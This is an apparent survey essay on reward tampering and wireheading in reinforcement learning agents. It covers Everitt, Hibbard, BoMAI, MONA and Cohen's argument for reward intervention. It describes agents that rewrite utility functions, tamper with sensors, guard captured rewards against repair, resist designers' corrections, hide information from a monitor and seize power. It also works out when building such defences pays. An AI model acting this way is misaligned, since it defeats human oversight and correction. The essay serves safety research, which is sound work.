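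A self-model can still affect what the hedonistic agent does before the switch. Suppose that once its utility is fixed at 1, the agent stops protecting itself and has a 1% chance of being destroyed after each step. If it does not foresee its own neglect, it expects 10 from switching and does so at once. If it foresees the neglect, it expects only 9.17. It could first spend two steps building automatic defences that remove the risk, while still earning its usual 0.6 per step. This plan is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 8.1 = 9.24, so the agent should build them before switching. If the defences took three steps to build, the plan would be worth only about 8.92, and the agent should switch without them.

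The LessWrong commenter was therefore right that a self-model can help only before the agent fixes its reward, but help at that stage may be enough. Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes and do not settle which is more likely. In their worst case, the hedonistic agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards. In the milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

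If its designers gave the realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

### When the protected goal is reward itself

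The chess agent's original utility function was simply the reward it received. A realistic version would refuse to change this function to "return 1", but it could alter the chess program so that every move brought a reward of 1. Its original function would then score each step at 1, making the plan worth 10, against 6 for honest chess. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their third theorem, which shows that the agent will not change its utility function, does not cover tampering with the function's inputs. They reserve the word "wireheading" for such tampering.

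A realistic agent of this kind would not take the final step in the LessWrong account, which is to set its utility function to "return 1". Suppose it has altered the chess program, and after each step an administrator has a 1% chance of repairing the program unless the agent prevents it. If the agent set its utility function to "return 1", it would no longer have a reason to prevent the repair, and after the repair its careless play would earn 0.1 per step. By its original function, the switch would lower the value of the future from 10 to about 9.26, so the agent keeps its interest in reward and goes on guarding the altered program.

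Both versions are pure reinforcement learners, but they differ in where the reward function is. If it is part of the agent's own code and the agent values whatever number that code will return, the agent is hedonistic and will rewrite the code. An agent that receives reward from outside, and judges the future by its present goal of receiving it, will protect that goal while tampering with the source of the reward. The inert agent in the LessWrong argument must be the first kind.

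### Scoring histories and models instead of rewards

Designers can remove the incentive to tamper with incoming rewards only by giving the agent something else to score. According to Hibbard, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this met their designers' goals. Dewey used the name "observation-utility" for agents that score their history of observations and actions directly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) discuss this kind of scoring as "history-based rewards" in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

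A dish-washing robot of this type might count the clean dishes in its camera picture. It has no reward wire to tamper with, and if it scores every plan with its present function, it gains nothing by rewriting that function. But it could still tape a photograph of clean dishes over the lens, which would score as well as washing the dishes if the function gives credit only for the latest picture.

In principle, scoring the full history can prevent this too, because the history includes the robot's actions. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, designers can use a function that stops giving reward once the agent departs from that policy. But designers who could write down the policy would have no need for a reward function. A practical function has to reward finished work whatever route the agent took to it, without also rewarding faked evidence. A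 history-based function also cannot stop an agent that judges plans by whatever function will be in force, because the original function cannot lower the agent's reward once the agent has replaced it.

Hibbard's model-based utility functions score the agent's learned model of the world. The agent matches a description supplied by its designers, such as "the dishes in this kitchen", to something in the model, and computes utility from the model's estimate of that thing's state:

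u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

Here q is the learned model and z is a possible history of its hidden states. The sum weights the utility of each z by its probability, given the agent's past actions and observations.

The first of his two examples has three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly states the third. It can also use a delusion box to set what it sees. The variables follow a regular pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks it, so old observations gradually become unreliable. Using the box would make the agent's estimates of the third variable worse, so it leaves the box off. In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable that can change only at every fourth step. With the box off, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, averaging 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it turns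 the box on and has to guess.

The same reasoning applies to the dish robot if its model is good. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that the dishes are clean after washing and a 5% chance if the robot has only taped a photograph over the lens. The robot then scores washing at 0.95 and the photograph at 0.05. But if its model does not distinguish the dishes from a picture of them, the photograph also scores 0.95. This design therefore removes the robot's incentive to feed itself inputs it knows are false, but the robot could still choose an action that scores well only because of a false belief.

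Hibbard acknowledges other gaps. The designers' description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The agent also starts with a different utility function that makes it learn about the environment, and it is protected only once the model-based function takes over. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict what comes next, so it loses its reason to keep them accurate, though it has nothing to gain from faking them.

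### Agents that keep using their current reward function

Everitt and colleagues say Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose a solution to tampering with the reward function itself. He designed an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code but would evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. At step k, an ordinary reward maximizer adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that step. A current-reward-function agent instead adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses the setting from step k throughout, so replacing the function later cannot directly raise the sum.

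A later function can still matter indirectly, because it will determine the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account, like the realistic chess agent, from agents that plan as though their present function would guide every future action, like the ignorant chess agent.

They compare these agents in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on certain tiles.

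| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, considers later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

An agent that considers later changes to its reward function protects a mistaken goal from correction, whereas one that ignores them lets the user correct it but also does nothing to protect its reward function from an accident. The same ignorance exposed the chess agent to self-damage, but it is useful here if the people in charge make good corrections. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that ordinary Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions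 it actually takes, may naturally consider them.

Their proofs use causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through the function, to the reward it is adding up. Such a chain makes a reason possible but doesn't guarantee one. For both kinds of agent, the results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world. If others could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the agent that considers later changes, the results also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

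False inputs remain a problem for both. In a second grid world, the agent sees four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can cover tiles in its view with fake diamonds, and it gets the most reward by covering all four and then going to the goal area. Keeping the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function already rewards fake diamonds. The agent has some reason to keep its view clear if it navigates with the same camera that the reward function uses, but not if the reward function has a separate camera.

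Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the current reward function with Hibbard's idea, so that the function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The reward then depends on how the agent's predictive model encodes those beliefs. A model might encode 90% confidence in a clean sink as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first format would then reward the opposite of what it should. An agent that considers later changes may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, which could make it resist further training. An agent that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model.

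Even the combined design works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. It also cannot correct a reward function that rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues also examine designs that learn the intended reward from people, but those raise separate questions about the agent's uncertainty.

### Agents that learn to predict their own values

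A realistic agent has to know what each modification of itself would do. An agent with limited computing power often can't know this, because it can't use its present machine to simulate in time what it would decide with a larger one. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that the agent learn the effects from its own record. At step t it calculates how much utility followed each earlier step i:

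past value = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱu(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

The division corrects for the short record, so a constant utility of 1 gives 1/(1 − γ) no matter how few steps have passed. The agent adds these values to its observations and learns a single model that predicts both the world and the values. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value and looks no further ahead. It doesn't need to assume what form it will have in the future. Hibbard compares this to predicting the strength of a chess program from its search depth before anyone has built the improved version.

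The agent's learning method favours short explanations, so the learned model tends to use the same rules for changes in the agent and changes in other machines. Hibbard applies this idea to improvements, but it also suggests an answer to the anvil problem. An agent that had watched an anvil crush another robot could infer that an anvil would crush it too.

Hibbard worries that an agent rewarded by humans may get more reward by manipulating or threatening them than by serving them. He therefore replaces their reward signals with a utility function in which the agent's model simulates humans and estimates how they would value a course of events. The designers must still choose which humans it simulates. If the agent uses people's values as they develop, it has an incentive to make people easier to please. If it judges everything by the values people hold at one moment, and its designers program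 it to move that moment forward over time, it may try to remove that instruction.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to keep up with people's changing values but give a value of 0 to any action that seems to have inflated them. The agent estimates how people before the action would value the events that followed it, and how people at later times would value the same events. Since the events are the same, Hibbard attributes any increase to a change in the people. He offers three versions of the test: the change must not be positive at any later time, the average change must not be positive, or a line fitted to the changes must not slope upwards.

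Suppose people's valuation of the same events is lower by 0.3 at first, unchanged at the next step, and higher by 0.2 at the step after that. The action passes the test of averages, because the changes add up to −0.1. It fails the strictest test because of the final increase. It also fails the test of the slope, which gives later changes more weight: 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The test of the slope would therefore detect some slow persuasion that the test of averages would miss.

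All three tests could also penalize harmless influence. If the robot taught its owner to cook and she came to value good meals more, the lesson might count as corruption. They also depend on how well the agent simulates people, so a wrong model is as dangerous as it was in Hibbard's earlier design. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent's learned model will prevent it from corrupting human values, and suggests that safety may have to rest on statistical confidence instead. Even a small error rate could matter, because people whose values the agent has already changed may no longer want to correct it.

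## Time discounting, planning horizons and the agent's clock

An agent that has gained control of its reward signal may have to forgo some reward for a while to protect the rest. Whether it does depends largely on how much it values future reward relative to immediate reward. A patient agent may stop collecting reward while it sets up defenses, whereas an impatient one with the same shortcut and the same understanding of the danger may keep collecting until somebody stops it.

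### When a defence is worth its cost

In an illustrative model with invented numbers, the dish-washing robot has taped its button down and receives a reward of 1 at every step. After each step, its owner disconnects the button for good with probability h, and every later reward is 0. The robot can instead spend k steps on a defence. It receives no reward during those steps and runs the same risk, but if the button is still connected at the end, it stays connected forever.

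If the robot just collects, a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ and arrives with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Its future is worth

1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

If it defends, the button survives the work with probability (1 − h)ᵏ, and the secure stream of reward begins k steps late. That plan is worth

(γ(1 − h))ᵏ × 1/(1 − γ).

The robot should therefore defend when

(γ(1 − h))ᵏ > (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

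Both sides are fractions of what a secure stream would be worth if it began at once. The left side is the fraction that remains after the delay and the risk of building, and the right side is the fraction that the robot gets without any defence. For a 1% risk per step and a defence that takes ten steps:

| γ | Left side | Right side | Value of collecting | Value of defending | Longest defence worth building |
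|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 3.2 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 50 | 82 | 34 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 91 | 895 | 216 steps |

The switch comes at a γ of about 0.976. At γ = 0.9 the robot would not give up even one step of reward for permanent safety. The chess agent with the same γ did find a two-step defence worthwhile, but it kept earning 0.6 per step while building it.

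Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent can discount by γ because it expects to die with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterward. This reading makes the result easier to understand. The robot with γ = 0.9 already faces a 10% risk per step that no fence can reduce, so removing another 1% risk hardly helps. With γ = 0.99, both risks are 1%, and removing one roughly doubles the robot's expected remaining lifetime.

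Greater danger makes the defence more attractive only up to a point. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the robot defends only if h is between about 0.12% and 28%. Below that range it has too little to gain, and above it the button will probably be gone before the defence is ready. As γ approaches 1, the right side falls to 0 while the left side approaches (1 − h)ᵏ, so a patient enough robot defends for any building time and any risk short of certainty. This assumes that the robot knows h, which a real agent would have to estimate.

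### Fixed, receding and growing horizons

With a discount factor, a reward's weight shrinks gradually with delay but never reaches zero. Many designs instead use a planning horizon, beyond which rewards count for little or nothing.

An agent with a fixed lifetime counts every reward equally up to a set step and ignores later rewards, so its horizon gets closer as it ages. An agent with a receding horizon always looks the same number of steps ahead, like a game program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead. An agent with a growing horizon looks further ahead as it ages. One way to produce a growing horizon is to weight the reward at step t by 1/t², counting from the agent's first step. At step 10, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, about half lies in the next 1,000 steps.

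The same ten-step defence against a 1% risk separates the designs:

| Design | Weight, at step k, of a reward at step t | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | γ to the power t − k | Builds if γ is above about 0.976 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until the last step, then 0 | Builds if at least 61 steps remain |
| Receding horizon of H steps | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | Builds if H is at least 61 |
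| Growing horizon | 1/t² | Collects until about step 50, then builds |

A fixed-lifetime agent that seizes its reward late in life will leave it unguarded, because too few steps remain to make defences worth building. The growing-horizon agent is harder to monitor. It builds no defences for its first 50 steps and then starts, as it had planned from the beginning, although neither its surroundings nor its program has changed. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a growing-horizon discount function for artificial agents, partly because it is one of the few under which an agent sticks to its plans.

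### When a later self overturns the plan

Lattimore and Hutter call an agent's discounting time consistent if the agent, on reaching a situation it planned for, still wants to do what it planned. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. They prove that discounting is time consistent exactly when

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onward,

where αₖ is a number that does not depend on t. The agent may shrink or stretch all its remaining weights together as it ages, but it must not change their ratios. If the weights depend only on how far away the reward is, geometric discounting, with its constant factor γ, is the only kind that passes. Fixed lifetimes and weights of 1/t² pass too, because a given step keeps the same weight until it arrives. Receding horizons fail, since a reward that counted for nothing yesterday can count in full today.

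The standard discounting formula keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time, but that doesn't prove a rational agent must use it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula because it was easy to work with, and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. People often depart from it. For example, many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern by giving a reward at delay n the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means less patience.

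Such an agent can plan to resist wireheading and then wirehead anyway. Suppose that κ = 1, and that at step 10 the robot will be able to take a shortcut that gives it a reward of 1 immediately but forfeits a reward of 2 that its owner would have given it two steps later. At step 0, the robot values the shortcut at 1/11, or about 0.09, and the owner's reward at 2/13, or about 0.15, so it plans to refuse the shortcut. At step 10, it values the shortcut at 1 and the owner's reward at only 2/3, so it takes the shortcut. A robot with γ = 0.9 would value the owner's reward at 1.62 times the shortcut's at every step up to step 10, so it would refuse the shortcut.

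A plan to defend a shortcut can fail for the same reason. Suppose the hyperbolic robot has seized its reward, and at any step it can give up a reward of 1 to build a defence that yields an extra reward of 2 after two steps. Building now has a discounted value of 2/3 − 1, which is a loss. Building four steps from now is worth 2/7 − 1/5, or about 0.09, the most for any starting time. At the next step the robot repeats the calculation and again prefers to wait four steps. It therefore never builds the defence, and an observer would find it hard to tell this robot from one that does not care about its future.

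Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme case of such delay. An agent can collect a single reward now or wait, and each wait raises the reward, from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. An agent with a receding horizon of two steps always sees a better reward one step away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would wait twice and collect 3/4. If an agent could keep improving its shortcut before using it, a short receding horizon might stop it from ever wireheading, though the same flaw would ruin its ordinary work.

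An agent that understands its own inconsistency can do better. Ten steps before the temptation, the hyperbolic robot should be willing to give up a little reward to lock the tape in a cupboard. It could also set a machine to build the defence on a timer, before it has another chance to put it off. Lattimore and Hutter formalize the problem as a game in which every later self is a separate player with its own weights. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a policy that no later self would gain by abandoning when its turn comes. There may be more than one such policy. The waiting example has two, both much better than collecting nothing; one collects 1/2 at once and the other collects 2/3 a step later.

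So time inconsistency is an unreliable protection for people. It weakens an agent's guard only while the agent has not noticed the problem or cannot bind itself to a plan. Small inconsistencies hardly matter, because the loss from changing plans is limited by how far the discount weights shift from step to step. Rounding errors and cutting off a geometric discount at a great depth therefore do little harm. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps carries about 0.004% of the weight.

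### Agents that look only a short way ahead

If patience makes an agent guard its reward, a designer could make it impatient. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do this by dividing the agent's life into episodes. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), considers only the current episode's reward when choosing actions. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It shows the operator text, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the reward for any remaining steps is 0.

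BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when it has already received every reward it cares about. Taking over the world to secure its reward would be useless, even if it knew how. It could still value control inside the room, since tricking the operator into typing 1 at every step would increase its reward within the episode. It also has some reason to keep the operator from leaving early, because opening the door ends the reward. But a defence is worthwhile only if it gains back the reward it gives up before the episode ends. With the figures used for the fixed-lifetime agent, an episode of 60 steps is too short to justify a ten-step defence, but one of 1,000 steps is easily long enough.

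Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in this design. The computer stores past rewards in memory, and an agent might believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator typed. It might then try to get the operator to start some process outside the room that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize world-models for the memory they use while predicting an episode. A model that tracks outside events during the episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. If that assumption holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes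 over some episodes to help it explore. Both results concern long-run behavior, and they apply to an agent that no computer could implement. For the period before BoMAI has learned enough, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for confidence.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single action and test the idea on trained systems. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training reinforces each action according to

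immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. No later reward counts. The dish-washing robot shows why the second term is needed: the first of its two steps on a dish earns nothing, so without approval a one-step agent has no more reason to pick up the sponge than the tape. The owner can supply one by approving of the sponge.

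In one of their tests, an agent can tamper with a sensor. The agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid and can push two boxes into a hole. It receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. Even if this took all 50 steps, the agent would receive 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended solution always yields less than 1.

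Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies for every horizon from one step to the whole episode. In their main test, approval came from a policy that does the task as intended. The one-step agent did not block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it performed well without tampering. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were also safe. Choosing a safe horizon in advance, however, requires knowing how many steps the shortest tampering scheme takes.

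They also trained neural networks on the same grid with PPO. Averaged over ten runs of each method, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera and MONA on pushing in a single box. They then started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. This shows that MONA keeps the agent from discovering the trick and also stops rewarding it if the agent already knows it.

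Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, and its whole benefit comes from the second box several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and reward that its present action produces. At γ = 0 the defence condition becomes 0 > 1, which is false, so a MONA agent would not give up a reward now to guard later ones unless its overseer approved of the guarding.

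Restricting the planning horizon does not prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. Africa and Ting's dominance lemma also covers γ = 0, and their self-grading models needed no foresight to give themselves a score of 1. Similarly, a MONA agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and argue that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect. That is plausible if the steps are small, but an agent that writes and runs a whole program in one step could carry out an entire scheme within it.

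An agent can also carry out a scheme longer than its planning horizon by accident, if the first step happens to be worthwhile in itself. For example, a robot that earns approval for tidying might put a box in front of the camera and then find that adding a second box brings immediate reward. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring an agent closer to the highest possible return. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

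Another experiment shows why approval must also come from the overseer's judgement of the plan rather than from its results. A language model summarized invented loan applications and then decided on each from its summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, but MONA did not. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a second, frozen model reached from the summary, the hidden signals returned, because the first model could steer the frozen one without having to cooperate with its own later self.

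An agent with a short planning horizon learns only plans whose merit its overseer can see. It can outperform its overseer, but it would probably never have found the 37th move with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016. Developers who want such discoveries have a reason to lengthen the horizon, but a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile for an agent to tamper and then guard what it has gained.

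### Tampering with the clock

A LessWrong commenter expected an agent to bypass whatever ties reward to time, and so lose any reason to protect its future, and suggested calling this "wire-clocking". Whether it works depends on which quantity the agent sums.

The usual objective is a discounted sum of rewards over the agent's own steps. The agent cannot raise this sum just by advancing its step counter, because a step without a reward adds nothing. It can, however, run faster and fit more rewarded steps into each second. Suppose the robot with γ = 0.99 takes one step per second, faces a 1% risk per second, and needs ten seconds to set up its defence. At this speed it defends itself. If it runs ten times faster, the risk falls to about 0.1% per step and the same defence takes 100 steps. The two sides of the condition are then 0.33 and 0.91, so the robot keeps collecting reward instead of defending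 itself. The faster clock also raises the value of its unguarded future from 50 to 91, out of a possible 100.

At a million steps per second, a threat one minute away is 60 million steps away and has practically no weight. The agent would notice it only in the last few thousandths of a second, too late to build anything. The commenter was nearly right about this case, but the agent has not collected all its reward. Its future is still worth about 100 at every step, so it would block a threat that it could stop instantly without giving up any reward.

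Clock speed affects other ways of summing reward over steps differently. At a million steps per second, an agent with a fixed lifetime of a billion steps would use them up in about 17 minutes and then have no future reward to lose. Speed has no such effect on the growing-horizon agent. After running for a year at any constant rate, it gives half of its remaining weight to the following year. If an agent sums its rewards without discounting or a time limit, a faster clock makes each second of survival worth more.

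Defining the objective over physical time removes most of the effect of the agent's speed. Suppose the robot discounts reward by 1% per second, however fast it runs. Running ten times as fast brings ten times as many rewards per second, but this multiplies the value of collecting and the value of defending by about the same factor, so a robot that built a defence at the slower speed will still build one. If the designers also define reward as a rate per second, running faster no longer brings extra reward.

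However, the robot has to learn the time from some clock, and if its discount depends on the clock's reading, it can tamper with that reading. It has an incentive to stop the clock, because every later reward would then keep its full weight, as if γ were 1, and permanent safety would be worth any finite delay. A robot that did this would be the most determined guard in the model, the opposite of what the commenter predicted.

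The prediction fits best if the agent cares about a stored total, like Omohundro's robot with its register of wins. If only the highest total ever reached counts, writing the largest possible number once achieves the goal, and nothing that happens to the robot afterward matters. If the total has to be there at some later date, the robot still has to protect it until then. It may even have to block further rewards, since on many machines adding 1 to the largest storable number produces the most negative one.

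## Uncertainty about the reward, the shortcut and the future

The robot that taped down its button knew that the tape would hold, that the button controlled its reward, and how likely its owner was to interfere. A real agent would have to estimate all of this. An agent that doubts a shortcut will work tends to hold back from trying it. Once it has captured its reward, doubt about whether the reward will last gives it a reason to build defences. An agent may also be unsure what its reward depends on, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a capable agent would tamper to find out.

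### Whether the shortcut works

Ring and Orseau's threshold compares using the delusion box forever with never using it. An agent can often do something cheaper, which is to try the shortcut once and go back to work if it fails. Suppose the robot earns w = 0.6 per step by washing dishes, a working shortcut would give it 1 at every step from then on, and a failed attempt costs it one step's reward. If p is the probability that the shortcut works, trying it is worth

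[p + (1 − p)γw] / (1 − γ),

while washing dishes forever is worth w/(1 − γ). The robot should therefore try whenever the odds against the shortcut, (1 − p)/p, are below

(1 − w)/w × 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 this allows odds of up to 6.7 to 1 against, and with γ = 0.99, up to 67 to 1. A patient robot has longer to benefit if the attempt succeeds, so it should try even shortcuts that are unlikely to work.

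The result changes if a failed attempt can lead the owner to disconnect the button permanently. The table gives the lowest p at which the robot should try.

| γ | Failure costs one step | 10% of failures end all reward | Every failure ends all reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% | 22% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.15% | 13% | 60% |

A small, temporary loss matters little to a patient robot. A modest chance of permanent disconnection deters it much better than the loss of a step's reward does, because a patient robot has more future reward to lose. The robot can weaken this deterrent by learning about the shortcut in safer ways, such as watching another robot try the tape or waiting until its owner is asleep to try it.

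A pessimistic agent, which judges each action by the worst outcome it still considers plausible, would be less likely to take the shortcut. If it considered permanent disconnection plausible, it would refuse the shortcut even at p = 0.95. But it would also refuse a lot of useful work that carried a small risk of disaster. If it did acquire the shortcut, pessimism could make it guard the tape more closely, since the worst plausible result of leaving the tape unguarded is losing it.

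A simple trained learner doesn't calculate any of this and tries whatever its exploration reaches. Suppose a Q-learner picks one of five actions at random on 10% of its steps. It then has a 2% chance at each step of taking any particular action it doesn't already favour, so it would find a one-action shortcut after about 50 steps. A shortcut that needs five such actions in a row would come up about once in 300 million attempts. Blind exploration is therefore unlikely to find a complicated shortcut, but a planner could work one out.

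### Two explanations of the same reward

Even an agent that understands its surroundings well may not know what its reward measures. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne build an argument on this uncertainty in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

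He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- On the distal model, reward equals the number on the box.
- On the proximal model, reward equals the number in front of the camera.

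If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward equally well. But if the agent held a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displayed 0.6, the distal model would predict a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model a reward of 1. The agent would receive 1, because its reward comes through the camera, and would have to give up the distal model. From then on, it would get the most reward by controlling what the camera films.

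Cohen's argument has six premises.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Before any test, it does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. An agent with enough possible actions could probably gain the power to control its own reward against human opposition, and an advanced agent would find a way to do so.
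6. An advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

To support the first premise, Cohen describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To score well overall, it must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points. The first four premises together imply that the agent will discover the benefit of tampering, and the last two imply that people will be unable to stop it. In an article on The Decoder, a site that covers AI, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leave people none to survive on.

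### Where the premises could fail

An agent with a strong prior in favour of the intended reading would not run the test. Cohen gives the example of a chess program, for which the hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and a routine that evaluates the game. He expects the program to take the simpler hypothesis for granted. It would also have trouble testing the alternative, because it can only move chess pieces.

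The dish-washing robot's odds formula shows roughly how strong this prior has to be. Under AIXI's weighting by program length, a proximal model that takes 30 more bits to write than the distal one starts at odds of about a billion to one against. If a test means losing a full step's reward of 0.6, it is worthwhile only when 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, exceeds 1.6 billion. If the difference is only 10 bits, about 1,500 steps are enough. An agent that faces billion-to-one odds and cares only about its next five rewards, a case Cohen mentions, would by testing risk 0.6 for an expected gain of two billionths.

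Cohen expects the difference to be small for agents that do varied work in the real world. Such agents already need detailed models of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. This is plausible but hard to check, because a trained network has no explicit list of hypotheses whose lengths anyone could compare.

Designers might try to create the right prior. One interviewer suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could amend the proximal model so that reward equals the number in front of the camera except when the designers signal otherwise. This makes the proximal model slightly more complicated and leaves the distal model unchanged. Enough such corrections might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers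 to find out whether that could work.

The premise that testing sacrifices little reward fails for an agent with a short planning horizon, because each test takes up a larger share of the reward it cares about. Cohen accepts this exception, and BoMAI's design relies on it. He also says he has designed an agent that violates the premise about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. A supervised agent could also lose a lot of reward by testing, since people might switch it off if they caught it holding paper in front of its camera. But a clever agent could look for a test that nobody would notice, and an agent that already knew how cameras and reward programs work might not need a test.

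The premises about power are harder to assess. When an interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, Cohen agreed that it is hard. He argues that an agent too weak to succeed would expect people to switch it off for trying, so it would have reason to behave. If he is right, good behaviour by weaker agents is poor evidence about stronger ones, which also makes his prediction difficult to test before an agent is strong enough to succeed.

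Using other AI systems as guards might not help. If the guards also seek reward, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they don't interfere. Two equally capable agents could make a similar deal, since a defence against comets would protect both reward sources. Designers could prevent such deals by giving the agents opposite rewards, so that one gains whatever the other loses. Cohen thinks this arrangement is unstable, because one agent might gain a lasting advantage, for example by persuading people not to trust the other. The argument doesn't cover guards that aim at something other than reward.

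### Treating reward as evidence

Designers could also build an agent that uses its reward as evidence about what they want, instead of as the thing to maximize. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study how far this helps. In their model each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward

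R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where the corruption function Cₛ describes how state s distorts the signal. In most states it changes nothing. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it reads 1 whatever the true reward is.

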